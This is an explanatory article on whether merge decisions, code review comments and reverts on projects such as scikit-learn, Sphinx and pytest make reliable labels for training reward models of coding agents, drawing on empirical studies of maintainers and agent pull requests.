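In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed patches for their own projects. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified. AI models had written 296 of the patches, and the other 47 were the human patches that the projects had originally merged. The researchers asked the maintainers to accept each patch or request changes, and did not tell them who had written it.

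The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 before comparing it with the model's test score. On average, the test scores were 35 points higher than the unadjusted acceptance rates and about 24 points higher than the adjusted ones. Some patches that passed the tests did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers' decisions therefore provide information that test results do not. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, which had a single attempt, because human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

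For training, the 68 percent matters more than the gap, because it helps estimate how accurately any model could predict a merge. Suppose half of all patches are good and half are bad, and each maintainer misjudges one patch in five, independently of the others. Two maintainers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, of cases. A second maintainer would also accept 68 percent of the patches the first had accepted. A model that always told good patches from bad ones would match one maintainer's decision only 80 percent of the time, and no model could do better from the code alone.

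The ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across patches. If every patch had the same 68 percent chance of acceptance, a model could do no better than to predict a merge every time. It would be right 68 percent of the time and learn nothing about code. The experiment cannot show how the disagreement is spread because it included no human patches that the projects had rejected.

Real decisions are probably more repeatable than 68 percent suggests. If reviewers were interchangeable, a patch that one had accepted should be at least as likely as the average patch to be accepted by another. But *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) found that maintainers had merged 72 percent of 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 GitHub projects. Unless the three projects are unusually selective, the maintainers in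 the experiment were either stricter than usual or missing something.

The maintainers lacked some of the information behind the original merge decisions. They could not run the project's automated checks, and the original decision may have come from a colleague who had followed the whole discussion. The issues were also old, so a project's standards may have changed since the original merge. Requesting changes is milder than refusing a patch, and the maintainers rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, so many would probably have needed only small edits. But the maintainers may have recognised some patches as code already in their project, which would have raised the acceptance rate. With only 47 patches, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 55 to 81 percent for that rate.

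### What a closure records

Even a perfectly repeatable decision on a pull request may have little to do with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) studies the reasons for decisions on pull requests by coding agents, AI systems that edit code and run tools over many steps. The study used AIDev, a large dataset of these pull requests on GitHub, and included only those on which a person had commented.

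Of the 353 rejections examined, 126 (35.7 percent) were attributed to the agent because checks or tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2 percent) had workflow causes, such as a duplicate pull request or one opened only as a test. The remaining 117 (33.1 percent) had no visible reason. Agent failure could therefore account for anywhere from 36 percent of the rejections, if it caused none of the unexplained ones, to 69 percent, if it caused all of them.

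Other researchers have read rejected pull requests from the same dataset, so their samples may overlap. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares five agents with human contributors. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers all kinds of task, while *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines changes meant to make programs faster or less wasteful.

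| Study | Rejections | No visible reason | Another common reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | Workflow causes, 31% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | Duplicates, 23% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | Inactivity, 17% |
| Qi and colleagues | 480 | 61% | Inactivity, 9% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 | 69% | Replaced by another change, 9% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, humans | 109 | 62% | Replaced by another change, 16% |

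The shares vary partly because the researchers used different criteria for which pull requests to count. Peralta and colleagues had already removed pull requests without human comments, while Ehsani and colleagues counted only those that nobody had meaningfully reviewed. Interpreting the reasons also requires judgement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two readers beyond chance and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.61 for Abujadallah and colleagues. For Ehsani and colleagues, it rose from 0.55 to 0.91 after they refined their categories.

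Maintainers are silent nearly as often with human contributors as with agents, so reluctance to answer a machine doesn't fully explain the silence. Technical faults were also a minor reason for closing pull requests before agents arrived. *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* (2017) cites research in which purely technical reasons explained the closure of only about 13 percent of the pull requests reviewed.

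A reward model most needs open disagreement about how to write the code, but such disagreement is rare. In the sample from Nakashima and colleagues, a clumsy or inefficient design was the stated reason for six of the 109 human rejections, and a bug or broken compatibility for one. Some pull requests closed without explanation may have been rejected for similar reasons, but the record doesn't show how many.

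Rejections in favour of another change look more promising, because the maintainer may have compared two answers to the same request. But the replacement is not always an improvement. Ehsani and colleagues quote a maintainer who closed a pull request because a larger one had absorbed its changes. Labelling the first version worse would mark accepted code as unwanted, the same error that occurs when GitHub fails to detect a squashed merge.

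Some closures involve no human decision. The agent Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and inactivity accounted for 32 percent of its rejections in the sample from Nakashima and colleagues. In other cases, people had opened a pull request just to see what an agent would do.

Merges are also ambiguous. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 288 (79.1 percent) were merged without visible revision. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback. In another 28, a reviewer added commits before merging, so the label "accepted" applies partly to the reviewer's code. Those commits mostly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automated checks and local conventions. The remaining 20 pull requests were unclear.

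### Who submits and who decides

The person who submits a pull request often also decides whether to merge it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) examined 3.3 million closed pull requests from 11,230 GitHub projects in *Pull Request Decision Explained*. The submitter had personally merged or closed 43.6 percent of them, and most of these submitters were core members of the project. Such a merge adds little evidence of preference beyond the commit itself, since the same person made both choices. A closure may only mean that the submitter withdrew the change.

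People who use coding agents often merge their agent's work quickly. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, users had merged 306 from their own agents, 209 of them within an hour. Nearly all of these fast merges had no comments. In one, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, took four minutes to merge a fix that was supposed to store a calculation for reuse. The new code never set a value it needed to recognise the stored result, so it repeated the calculation every time.

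Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried to predict merges from 46 factors, such as the submitter's experience and the number of changed files, without looking at what the code did. Given a random merged pull request and a random unmerged one, their model would rank the merged one higher about 82 percent of the time. The strongest factor was whether the submitter also made the merge decision. The next was how long the pull request stayed open, which nobody knows when it is submitted. A reward model could therefore predict merges this accurately without having learned anything about good code.

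Social ties also predict acceptance when the submitter and the person who decides are different people. Tsay and colleagues found that the odds of a merge were 2.87 times as high if the submitter followed the person who closed the pull request on GitHub, but only 1.17 times as high if the pull request included tests. Starting from the average acceptance rate of 72 percent, the follow would raise the rate to about 88 percent, and the tests would raise it to about 75 percent.

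This doesn't prove favouritism, because people who follow a maintainer may know the project better and write more suitable changes. The evidence on outsiders is mixed. Tsay and colleagues found that people with direct access to the project were more likely to have their pull requests accepted, while *A Preliminary Analysis on the Effects of Propensity to Trust* cites earlier findings that maintainers treat outsiders and core members equally.

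Research on gender comes closer to separating the effect of who the contributor is from the effect of the code. Terrell and others compared women whose GitHub profiles revealed their gender with women whose profiles did not. According to *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022), among outsiders to a project, the acceptance rate was 10.2 percent lower for women whose gender was visible, while among insiders there was almost no difference. The groups may differ in other ways, since users decide what their profiles reveal. *Including Everyone, Everywhere* (2020) describes a study by Rastogi and others of contributors from 17 countries. Acceptance varied by country and was higher when the evaluator and contributor came from the same country.

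These influences may correlate with the code itself, because contributors from one company or country may share habits, such as how they name variables or phrase descriptions. A reward model can pick up these habits from the text even if the trainer removes every name, and so learn the maintainers' bias as a preference about code. If the influences were unrelated to the code, they would act like random label noise.

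### The repository's history with agents

Qi and colleagues measured how much the code matters to the merge decision compared with the repository that receives it. They studied 1,262 performance fixes by six agents in 582 repositories. Maintainers or operators had decided on 1,105 of these fixes and merged 57 percent. The researchers then fitted a series of models to predict the decision, adding one group of factors at a time.

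| Information available to the model | Fit |
|---|---|
| Type of problem, tests, measurements, size, review and popularity | 0.053 |
| + which agent, and how it described the change | 0.119 |
| + shape of the diff, such as the share of deleted lines | 0.144 |
| + whether the fix adds new files or shared components | 0.145 |
| + the repository's history with agents | 0.232 |

A repository's history improves the model's predictions of acceptance more than any other single factor, but even the full model leaves most of the variation unexplained. Projects that had merged at most 40 percent of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33 percent of the fixes studied, while those that had merged more than about 90 percent accepted 84 percent. The kind of problem, the tests and any attached measurements made no detectable difference in the full model.

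Two pull requests to crewAI, a toolkit for building agents, show the problem. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, duplicated some text. The pull request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. A trainer who used both outcomes as preference labels would have the same edit marked as both rejected and accepted.

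Pooling data from many agents can also create apparent preferences that no maintainer has. Rejected fixes had longer descriptions than merged ones, with a median of 271 words against 97, but within Codex, Copilot and Devin individually, length made no difference to whether a fix was merged. Codex writes short descriptions, and its operators usually merge its work themselves, while Copilot and Devin write long ones and depend on somebody else to merge. A reward model trained on the pooled data might therefore learn to penalize long descriptions.

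Qi and colleagues also ran some of the fixes to see whether they worked. They sampled 30 rejected fixes that reported a measurement and managed to run 23. They confirmed the claimed improvement fully in six, partly in four and not at all in 13. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered an improvement that met the researchers' standard, three delivered less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

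The two sets are not comparable, because the researchers selected them differently and tested the merged fixes more thoroughly, so they can't show whether maintainers are good at picking fixes that work. But the results for merged fixes show that a merge is weak evidence of performance, at least for small fixes that are easy to run in isolation. In 14 of the 30, the program also behaved differently on inputs that the tests did not cover, in ways the description did not mention. One fix to a Java library introduced a faster search that could miss a stored entry, and the project later had to repair it.

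### Choosing between two patches from the same place

Qi and colleagues tested whether merges reflect anything in the code. They assembled 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. They removed the outcomes and gave a language model, Claude Opus, the titles, descriptions and parts of the diffs in random order, then asked which fix it would merge. It picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, where guessing would average 20.

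This is the best evidence here that merges reflect a preference about code. The general attitude of a repository's maintainers to agents and the agent's identity can't explain the result, because both were the same within each pair, so the text of the change must have contained some clue to the decision. The model tended to choose the patch that was easier to read and replaced existing code, and to reject the one that added caches, options or helper modules. Simpler rules did much worse. Choosing the fix with the larger share of deleted lines picked the merged one in 24 pairs, and choosing the smaller fix did so in 23.

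The score is almost suspiciously high. If maintainers misjudged one patch in five, as in the earlier calculation, even a perfect judge would pick the merged patch in only 80 percent of such pairs, or 32 of 40. Decisions within a repository may be more repeatable than that, or the model may have had an advantage. A merged patch can include improvements made during review, in which case the model was given a cleaner version than the maintainer first saw. The pull requests were also public, so some outcomes could have been in the model's training data. And with 40 pairs, the true rate could be from about 68 to 91 percent.

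The clues also matter more in some projects than in others. Qi and colleagues found that fixes with a larger share of deletions among their changed lines were clearly more likely to be merged in repositories with moderate merge rates, but they found no clear effect in repositories that rarely accepted agents' work. A trainer would therefore learn more from projects that judge each patch individually than from those that accept or refuse nearly everything.

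### Building pairs that cancel the bias

The same design can make better training data. Suppose the chance of a merge depends on the code's reward, r, and on an advantage, b, that the author has in that repository:

P(merge) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r + b)))

If the log-odds of a merge are r + b, where r is the quality of the change and b is the effect of the contributor's reputation, a trusted contributor (b = 2) who submits a change with r = 0 has an 88 percent chance of a merge. An unknown contributor (b = −2) who submits a better change, with r = 1, has only a 27 percent chance. A reward model trained on such outcomes would usually learn to score the worse code higher.

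Now suppose the unknown contributor submits both changes and the project merges exactly one. The merged change is the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73 percent, whatever the value of b. The advantage multiplies the odds of both changes by the same factor, so it cancels and leaves the Bradley-Terry formula.

The cancellation is exact only if b stays the same, but contributors gain trust over time, so the two pull requests should be close in date. They should also make similar kinds of changes. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84 percent of agents' documentation changes and 64 percent of their bug fixes, so a pair with one of each may show only that documentation is easier to accept. Excluding decisions that submitters made on their own pull requests would also help.

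These rules discard a lot of data. Only 74 of the repositories that Qi and colleagues studied had both a merged and a rejected performance fix. The rules exclude projects that merge everything or nothing. A trainer who used all kinds of changes, not only performance fixes, would find more pairs.

Pairing doesn't correct for pull requests that were closed for reasons unrelated to the code. Suppose half of the closures are like this, and in those pairs the merged change is better only half the time. If the true gap in the other pairs is 2, the merged change is better in 88 percent of them. Across all pairs, it is better in 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 69 percent. A reward model trained without accounting for the unrelated closures would infer a gap of only 0.8.

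A trainer can instead estimate, for each closure, the probability q that it was about the code. The expected chance that the merged change is better then becomes

q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × 0.5

where d is the gap and σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability. When q is close to 1, the pair counts almost fully. When it is close to 0, as for one of Devin's automatic closures, the pair teaches the model almost nothing.

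Estimating q is the hard part. Clues include failed checks, a reviewer's objection, the time to closure and who closed the pull request. Nakashima and colleagues tested simple rules for detecting unexplained closures, such as checking whether someone who had left no comment closed the pull request within 45 days. Averaged over explained and unexplained closures, this rule was right 73 percent of the time. It identifies which closures lack a stated reason but cannot supply the reason, so a trainer would still need a sample in which maintainers say why they closed each pull request.

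Peralta and colleagues suggest treating silent closures separately or leaving them out. Leaving them out is simpler, but it would give more weight to the kinds of project whose maintainers explain their decisions, and it would lose some information. Among Copilot fixes that were merged or rejected without comment, Qi and colleagues found that deletions made up a median of 23 percent of the changed lines in merged fixes and 13 percent in rejected ones. The merged fixes also came from repositories that were more receptive to agents, so these silent decisions probably reflect both the code and how receptive the project was to agents.

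## Code review comments as statements of what is wanted

Maintainers often close or merge a pull request without a word, but a reviewer who wants something changed usually has to write down what it is. In the example, the reviewer's comment on `return 0` gives a reason and requests a change, and its position ties both to a single line. With the two versions of the code, it forms a triple:

| Part | In the example |
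|---|---|
| Code before | `return 0` when the list is empty |
| Comment | "An empty list has no average. Please raise an exception instead." |
| Code after | `raise ValueError("empty list")` when the list is empty |

The two versions alone would show that the contributor replaced a zero with an exception, but not why, or which other edits in the commit mattered. Unlike a merge decision, the comment also describes the better version the reviewer wants.

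A trainer can teach a model to write the review comment from the original code, or to write the revised code from the original code and the comment. The two versions of the code can also form a preference pair, with the comment as part of the request.

### The CodeReviewer dataset

*Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) introduced CodeReviewer, a language model, and defined three tasks: judging whether a change is ready to accept, writing a review comment, and revising the code in response to one. Most research on these tasks starts from the dataset behind CodeReviewer. The data come from public GitHub projects in nine programming languages and include about 176,600 triples, each containing the original code, a review comment, and the revised code.

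In the comment-writing task, the model's input is usually only the part of the diff that the reviewer commented on. The reviewer may have read the whole project, the issue and earlier discussion. Training still treats the reviewer's comment as the right answer, so the model has to produce it from a few lines of code.

### Which comments are unsuitable for training

In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 383 randomly chosen pairs of diffs and comments from CodeReviewer's training data. They judged whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write from the diff alone. They answered no for 184 pairs (48 percent), which they call misaligned.

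| Problem | Pairs | Main cases |
|---|---|---|
| No action requested | 98 | 56 questions, 32 remarks or acknowledgements |
| Depends on missing context | 61 | 44 comments needing knowledge from outside the diff, 14 about other lines in the file |
| Unclear meaning | 25 | 20 vague or incomplete comments, 5 from reviewers unsure whether there was a problem |

*Too Noisy to Learn* (2025), an earlier study of the same dataset, used a different standard. It labeled 98 of 270 comments (36 percent) as noisy, and Centellas-Claros and colleagues reused those labels.

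Many of these comments are bad training data only for models that write comments. A reviewer may ask for an exception because another module relies on it, which no model could infer from the diff. But a model that revises code receives the comment as input, so the reviewer has already supplied the missing knowledge. Such comments may be the most valuable evidence of preferences, because they contain information that the code doesn't. The reviewer's request in `average` is a borderline case, since returning zero might be acceptable in another project. A question such as "Why return zero here?" may be a request for information or a polite objection, and the contributor's next commit may show which.

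Centellas-Claros and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the unsuitable pairs. They tried GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini with three sets of instructions, with and without the diff. In one of the better configurations, GPT-3.5-turbo kept 167 of the 383 pairs, which raised the share of suitable pairs from 52 percent to 71 percent. But it discarded 80 of the 199 suitable pairs and kept 48 unsuitable ones. GPT-4o-mini often rejected far more. With one set of instructions, it kept only 16 of the 270 comments from *Too Noisy to Learn*. All 16 were valid, but it discarded 156 other valid comments.

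Neither adding the list of problems to the instructions nor showing the models the diff made much difference. Both models are old, and current ones would probably follow the instructions better. Someone would still have to decide whether a question or a comment that depends on context belongs in the data.

A trainer could also judge comments by who wrote them. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposed training methods that use reviewers' past work on a project as a signal of quality. Experienced reviewers probably know better what the project needs, but this approach also gives more weight to the preferences of established members.

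### Rewriting comments

A trainer can have a language model rewrite poor comments instead of discarding them. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) introduced CuRev, a rewritten version of the CodeReviewer data. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui describe the method and add a second version, CuRev+.

They first had Llama 3.1 70B score all 176,613 comments from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and conciseness, and classify their tone and purpose. It rated 1.2 percent as uncivil. They removed only the 5,895 comments (3.3 percent) that scored below 4 for relevance, far fewer than the 48 percent that Centellas-Claros and colleagues found misaligned. A comment can be relevant to a change without being predictable from the diff. The removed comments included "This is gross", which expresses a strong preference but not a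 reason.

For CuRev, Llama rewrote all 170,718 remaining comments to be clear, concise and polite without changing what the reviewer meant. For CuRev+, it rewrote only the 77,824 that had scored poorly, using ten good human comments as style examples each time. Ben Sghaier and colleagues then tested all three versions of the data on the same 20,000 review comments, using the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder.

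| Comments | Writing comments (BLEU) | Revising code (exact matches) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.71 | 408 |
| CuRev | 11.26 | 445 |
| CuRev+ | 11.05 | 463 |

BLEU scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference text. The gain in BLEU is hard to interpret because each trained model was apparently scored against comments from its own version of the data, and the rewritten comments are more predictable. In CuRev, 74 percent of comments begin with "Consider", so a model can gain points by starting with that word. Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may inflate CuRev's score.

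The test on revising code is fairer, because the target is the same human revision whichever comment the model receives. The rewritten comments raised exact matches only from 2.0 to 2.3 percent of the 20,000 cases. The score on CodeBLEU, which measures how similar the code is to the target, rose from 0.36 to 0.49 with CuRev+. Part of this gain may come from information Llama added from the code. Llama was given the diff while rewriting, so it could turn a vague remark into specific instructions for a much smaller model.

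That is useful for revising code, but it can attribute requests to reviewers that they never made. In one case, a reviewer complained, with some swearing, about how a function treated missing items and asked whether it should return −1 or 0. The CuRev version recommends returning 0, while the CuRev+ version asks for "a more explicit value or an exception". The reviewer had requested neither, and a trainer would learn opposite lessons about error handling from the two rewrites.

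The same thing seems to have happened on a large scale. Llama classified 62.6 percent of the original comments as prescriptive, meaning that the reviewer recommends a specific action. After rewriting, 90.2 percent were prescriptive in CuRev and 92.2 percent in CuRev+, and purely descriptive comments almost disappeared. Some of the new recommendations may spell out what the reviewer had implied, but others turn the reviewer's uncertainty into a request, as happened with the question about −1 and 0.

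Rewriting comments politely also hides how much the reviewer cared. One reviewer told a contributor to move constants to the top of a class, "where they should be". In CuRev, this became a suggestion to consider placing them there. If a reviewer demands one change and mildly suggests another, the difference in wording is evidence of how large the gap in reward is, and uniform phrasing removes that evidence. A trainer can preserve it by using the original comment to record what the reviewer wanted and the polite version only to teach tone.

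### Rewarding a comment for its wording or its effect

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRAL, a method that uses the code written after a review comment to judge the comment. CoRAL first trains a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model to imitate the human comments in the CodeReviewer data, then improves it through reinforcement learning with one of two rewards.

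The similarity reward compares the model's comment with the human one. A separate model converts each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reward rises as the two lists get closer. The model can therefore earn a high reward for making the same point in different words.

The revision reward instead measures the comment's effect. A second copy of CodeLlama, trained to revise code, uses the new comment to revise the original code. The reward depends on how closely this revision matches the one the contributor made. Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the match with CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU for code, and with the revising model's loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the contributor's revision.

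With either reward, the trainer subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those it had after imitation training. Without it, the model might learn to produce meaningless text that happens to score well.

Suppose the model comments on `return 0` with "An empty list has no average. Please return None instead." The similarity reward would probably be high because most of the comment repeats the reviewer's words, but the revising model would write `return None`, which doesn't match the contributor's exception. If the model instead wrote "Use ValueError so callers notice", the similarity reward might be lower, but the revision would match. The revision reward therefore depends more directly on what the reviewer wanted done.

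| Training | Median BLEU against human comments |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.05 |
| Revision reward, measured by loss | 7.31 |
| Similarity reward | 7.68 |
| Revision reward, measured by CrystalBLEU | 8.67 |

The revision reward measured by CrystalBLEU brought the comments closer to the wording of human ones than the similarity reward did, even though it never compares comments. This is plausibly because a comment can lead to the right revision only if it raises the right problem. The result depends on the measure, since the revision reward did worse than the similarity reward when it used the loss instead of CrystalBLEU.

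All of these scores are low, and *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) warns that automated metrics reveal very little about how well a method writes review comments. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3-mini judge which comments were more useful. It chose those from the version trained with CrystalBLEU over the imitation-only model's in 70 percent of comparisons, and the imitation-only model's in 25 percent. Its verdict matched a human's in 76 of 100 cases. They did not use o3-mini to compare the two rewards with each other, so the experiment doesn't show which reward produces more useful comments.

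The revision reward also has weaknesses. A comment that dictates the replacement code would score very well even without giving a reason, which is the part a model could apply elsewhere. Comments also earn similar rewards when most of the code stays the same whatever the reviewer asks for, which may be why the average CrystalBLEU reward was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning and rose only to 0.84. Finally, the reward is accurate only if the contributor's revision was what the reviewer wanted.

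### Labels from developers' responses

AI tools now write many review comments on real projects, and developers' responses to them can serve as labels. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool. They collected 332,693 of its comments from 239 GitHub repositories and kept the 31,073 that a developer had replied to. They sorted 297 of these by hand, then had GPT-5.1 label the rest.

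Developers accepted 36.4 percent of the comments, rejected 56.3 percent and passed 7.3 percent on to colleagues for discussion. These figures may understate how often developers follow the tool's advice, because someone who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while someone who disagrees has more reason to write back.

The reasons for rejection are more useful than the overall rate:

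| Reason | Share of 17,500 rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the compromise deliberately | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the pull request's purpose | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

In 42 percent of rejections, the suggestion was technically valid but the developer didn't want it, because they had made a deliberate compromise or preferred another style. These 7,345 cases show open disagreement about how to write code, which is rare in the records of rejected pull requests. One developer declined to add error handling to a function, replying, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." A trainer who saw only the unchanged code could not tell this choice from an oversight.

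Lin and colleagues then trained models to predict rejections from the comment and the diff. The best, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, identified 87 percent of the rejected comments, and 68 percent of the comments it flagged had been rejected. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 76 percent. If developers rejected 56.3 percent of the test comments, as in the full data, flagging every comment would score 72 percent, so the model did only slightly better than that. GPT-5.1, which wasn't trained on earlier responses, identified at most 15 percent of the rejections. A general model's prediction is evidently a poor substitute for the developer's own response, perhaps because many objections depend on plans and habits that the diff doesn't show.

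Another approach is to check whether developers change the code, ignoring what they write. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, did this for 4,486 comments by four AI tools and 1,166 comments by people, all in merged pull requests from the same 51 repositories. One language model extracted the specific suggestions from each comment, and another checked whether the later code implemented at least one of them. By this measure, developers addressed 60 percent of the human comments and 0.9 to 19.2 percent of the AI comments, depending on the tool. The tools relied on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current ones may do better.

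Trainers need to check whether later edits address the review comment. Sun and colleagues read a sample of comments on files that the contributor had changed afterwards. The later edits addressed 40 of 50 human comments, but only 18 of 50 from AI tools that comment on specific lines and 13 of 50 from AI tools that review a whole file. A trainer who counted any later edit as a response would therefore wrongly treat most of these AI comments as addressed, when developers had changed the files for other reasons.

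GitHub also lets people mark a discussion as resolved. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) counted an AI comment as useful if a person had marked its discussion as resolved or had replied with something like "fixed". By this rule, 37,512 of 53,086 comments, or 71 percent, were useful. But developers can also mark a discussion as resolved after deciding to do nothing, to clear it from the page.

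In the three studies, developers' acceptance rates for AI comments range from 1 to 71 percent. The studies cover different tools, projects and periods, so the choice of labeling rule explains only part of the range. The choice still matters a great deal for training a reward model, because a comment that a developer read, dismissed and marked as resolved would be a good example under one rule and a bad one under another.

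### Agreement and compliance

Even when a contributor clearly did what a comment asked, the comment may not have been a good one. Contributors want their pull requests merged, and arguing with a reviewer takes time. Sun and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests, so their data doesn't show which contributors agreed with a comment and which gave in. Human reviewers can often hold up a merge, while developers can usually ignore an AI tool, so the gap between 60 percent and 19 percent may partly reflect the human reviewers' authority.

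Developers with at most 124 earlier commits to the project addressed 16 percent of the AI comments that made a specific suggestion, while those with more than about 1,000 addressed 3 percent. Newcomers may make more of the mistakes that these tools can find, or be less confident about refusing bad advice.

Pressure to get a reviewer's approval could lower the share of addressed comments that are good. Suppose half of all comments are good, and contributors act on 90 percent of the good ones. If they feel free to refuse and act on only 10 percent of the bad ones, 90 percent of the addressed comments are good. If they need the reviewer's approval and act on 60 percent of the bad ones, the share falls to 60 percent (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30)).

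If the trainer wants to learn what the reviewer prefers, it matters less whether the contributor agreed with the change or merely complied. The contributor who replaced `return 0` may have thought the zero was sensible, but the comment still shows that the reviewer wanted an exception. It would be a mistake to record this as a preference they shared, or as proof that exceptions are better. Some requests only enforce a project's conventions, which a contributor can follow without having an opinion about them.

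Labeling review comments by the final code can also reward the wrong version of a request. Sun and colleagues describe an AI tool that reviewed a test for downsampling, which reduces the number of data points. The tool suggested checking that the first and last timestamps stayed exactly the same. An experienced developer refused, explaining that downsampling drops points and that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The tool then proposed allowing a difference of 0.02 seconds, and the developer added that check. A trainer who takes only the first comment in each discussion and labels it by the final code would reward the exact comparison, which the developer had rejected. Keeping the whole exchange would yield a preference pair in which the tolerant check is marked as better than the exact one.

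## Reverts and later bug fixes as evidence against a change

Some problems appear only after review, once people use the code. The rename in `average`, for example, broke somebody's program two months after the merge. When this happens, maintainers revert or fix the change, and a trainer could treat either response as evidence that the project should not have accepted the change as it was. This evidence has an advantage over merge decisions, which maintainers must make before they know how the code will work out.

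### Finding reverts

Git's revert command writes a standard message that begins with "Revert" and the title of the earlier commit, followed by "This reverts commit" and that commit's 40-character identifier. A script can search for this pattern, but it misses a revert if the developer rewrote the message or undid the change by hand.

In *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits*, Yan, Xia and colleagues (2019) measured how many reverted commits a search of commit messages misses, using 125,241 commits from ten Java projects. Messages alone identified 0.81 percent of commits as reverted. The researchers also compared the contents of changes, and counted a commit as reverted if a later commit removed exactly the lines that the first had added to a file and restored exactly the lines that the first had deleted. The two methods together found 3,171 reverted commits, or 2.53 percent, so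 messages had revealed only about a third of them.

Comparing contents also has limits. It counts a commit that changed ten files as reverted even if a later commit undoes the changes to only one of them. Both methods would miss the partial revert in `average`. The maintainer kept the `raise` line and wrote a new line, `if not xs:`, so the later commit does not exactly reverse the earlier one. A trainer could search for single lines that return to an earlier wording, as `def average(xs):` did, but would also find many coincidences, such as common import lines.

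### Why maintainers undo changes

*Why are Commits Being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) studied two proprietary and four open-source projects. Developers had reverted 1 to 5 percent of commits, after a median of 1 to 35 days depending on the project. The researchers identified 13 common reasons for reverting, whose frequency varied widely between projects. They concluded that better communication could have prevented many of the reverts. According to Yan and colleagues, the reasons include compilation errors and incomplete fixes, but also temporary workarounds and unnecessary features.

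A trainer should treat reverts differently depending on the reason for them. Code that doesn't compile is worse than the code it replaced. A temporary workaround may have been the right choice until the proper fix arrived, and an unnecessary feature may be well written. If maintainers remove a change because a release is close or another component isn't ready, they may merge the same code again a month later.

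Yan and colleagues used a tool that traces later bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, and checked how many of those commits had been reverted. The tool flagged 1,223 of the 3,171 reverted commits, or 39 percent. The share ranged from 16 percent in the data warehouse Hive to 55 percent in Eclipse's Java tools. Some of the remaining reverted commits may also have been faulty, because if a developer reverts a broken commit within an hour, nobody needs to write a separate fix for the tool to trace.

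Reverts remove good code along with bad. Zhao, Subotić and colleagues note in *Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (2025) that developers typically roll back a whole change while they look for the fault, then reintroduce the correct part. A trainer should therefore check whether a reverted change came back. If it came back with a correction, the two versions respond to the same request and make a good preference pair, with the second marked as better. If it came back unchanged, the revert is hardly evidence against it.

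Some projects make reverting deliberately hard. In the Linux kernel, a developer who wants to undo a change has to submit a new patch that explains why, and maintainers review it like any other. Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*, searched for explicit reverts of three kinds of kernel patch:

| Kind of patch | Reverted | Median time to revert |
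|---|---|---|
| Written by hand for a reported bug | 2.81% | 60 days |
| Written in response to a bug-finding tool's warning | 0.27% | 250 days |
| Generated by a tool from a fix pattern | 0.32% | 20 days |

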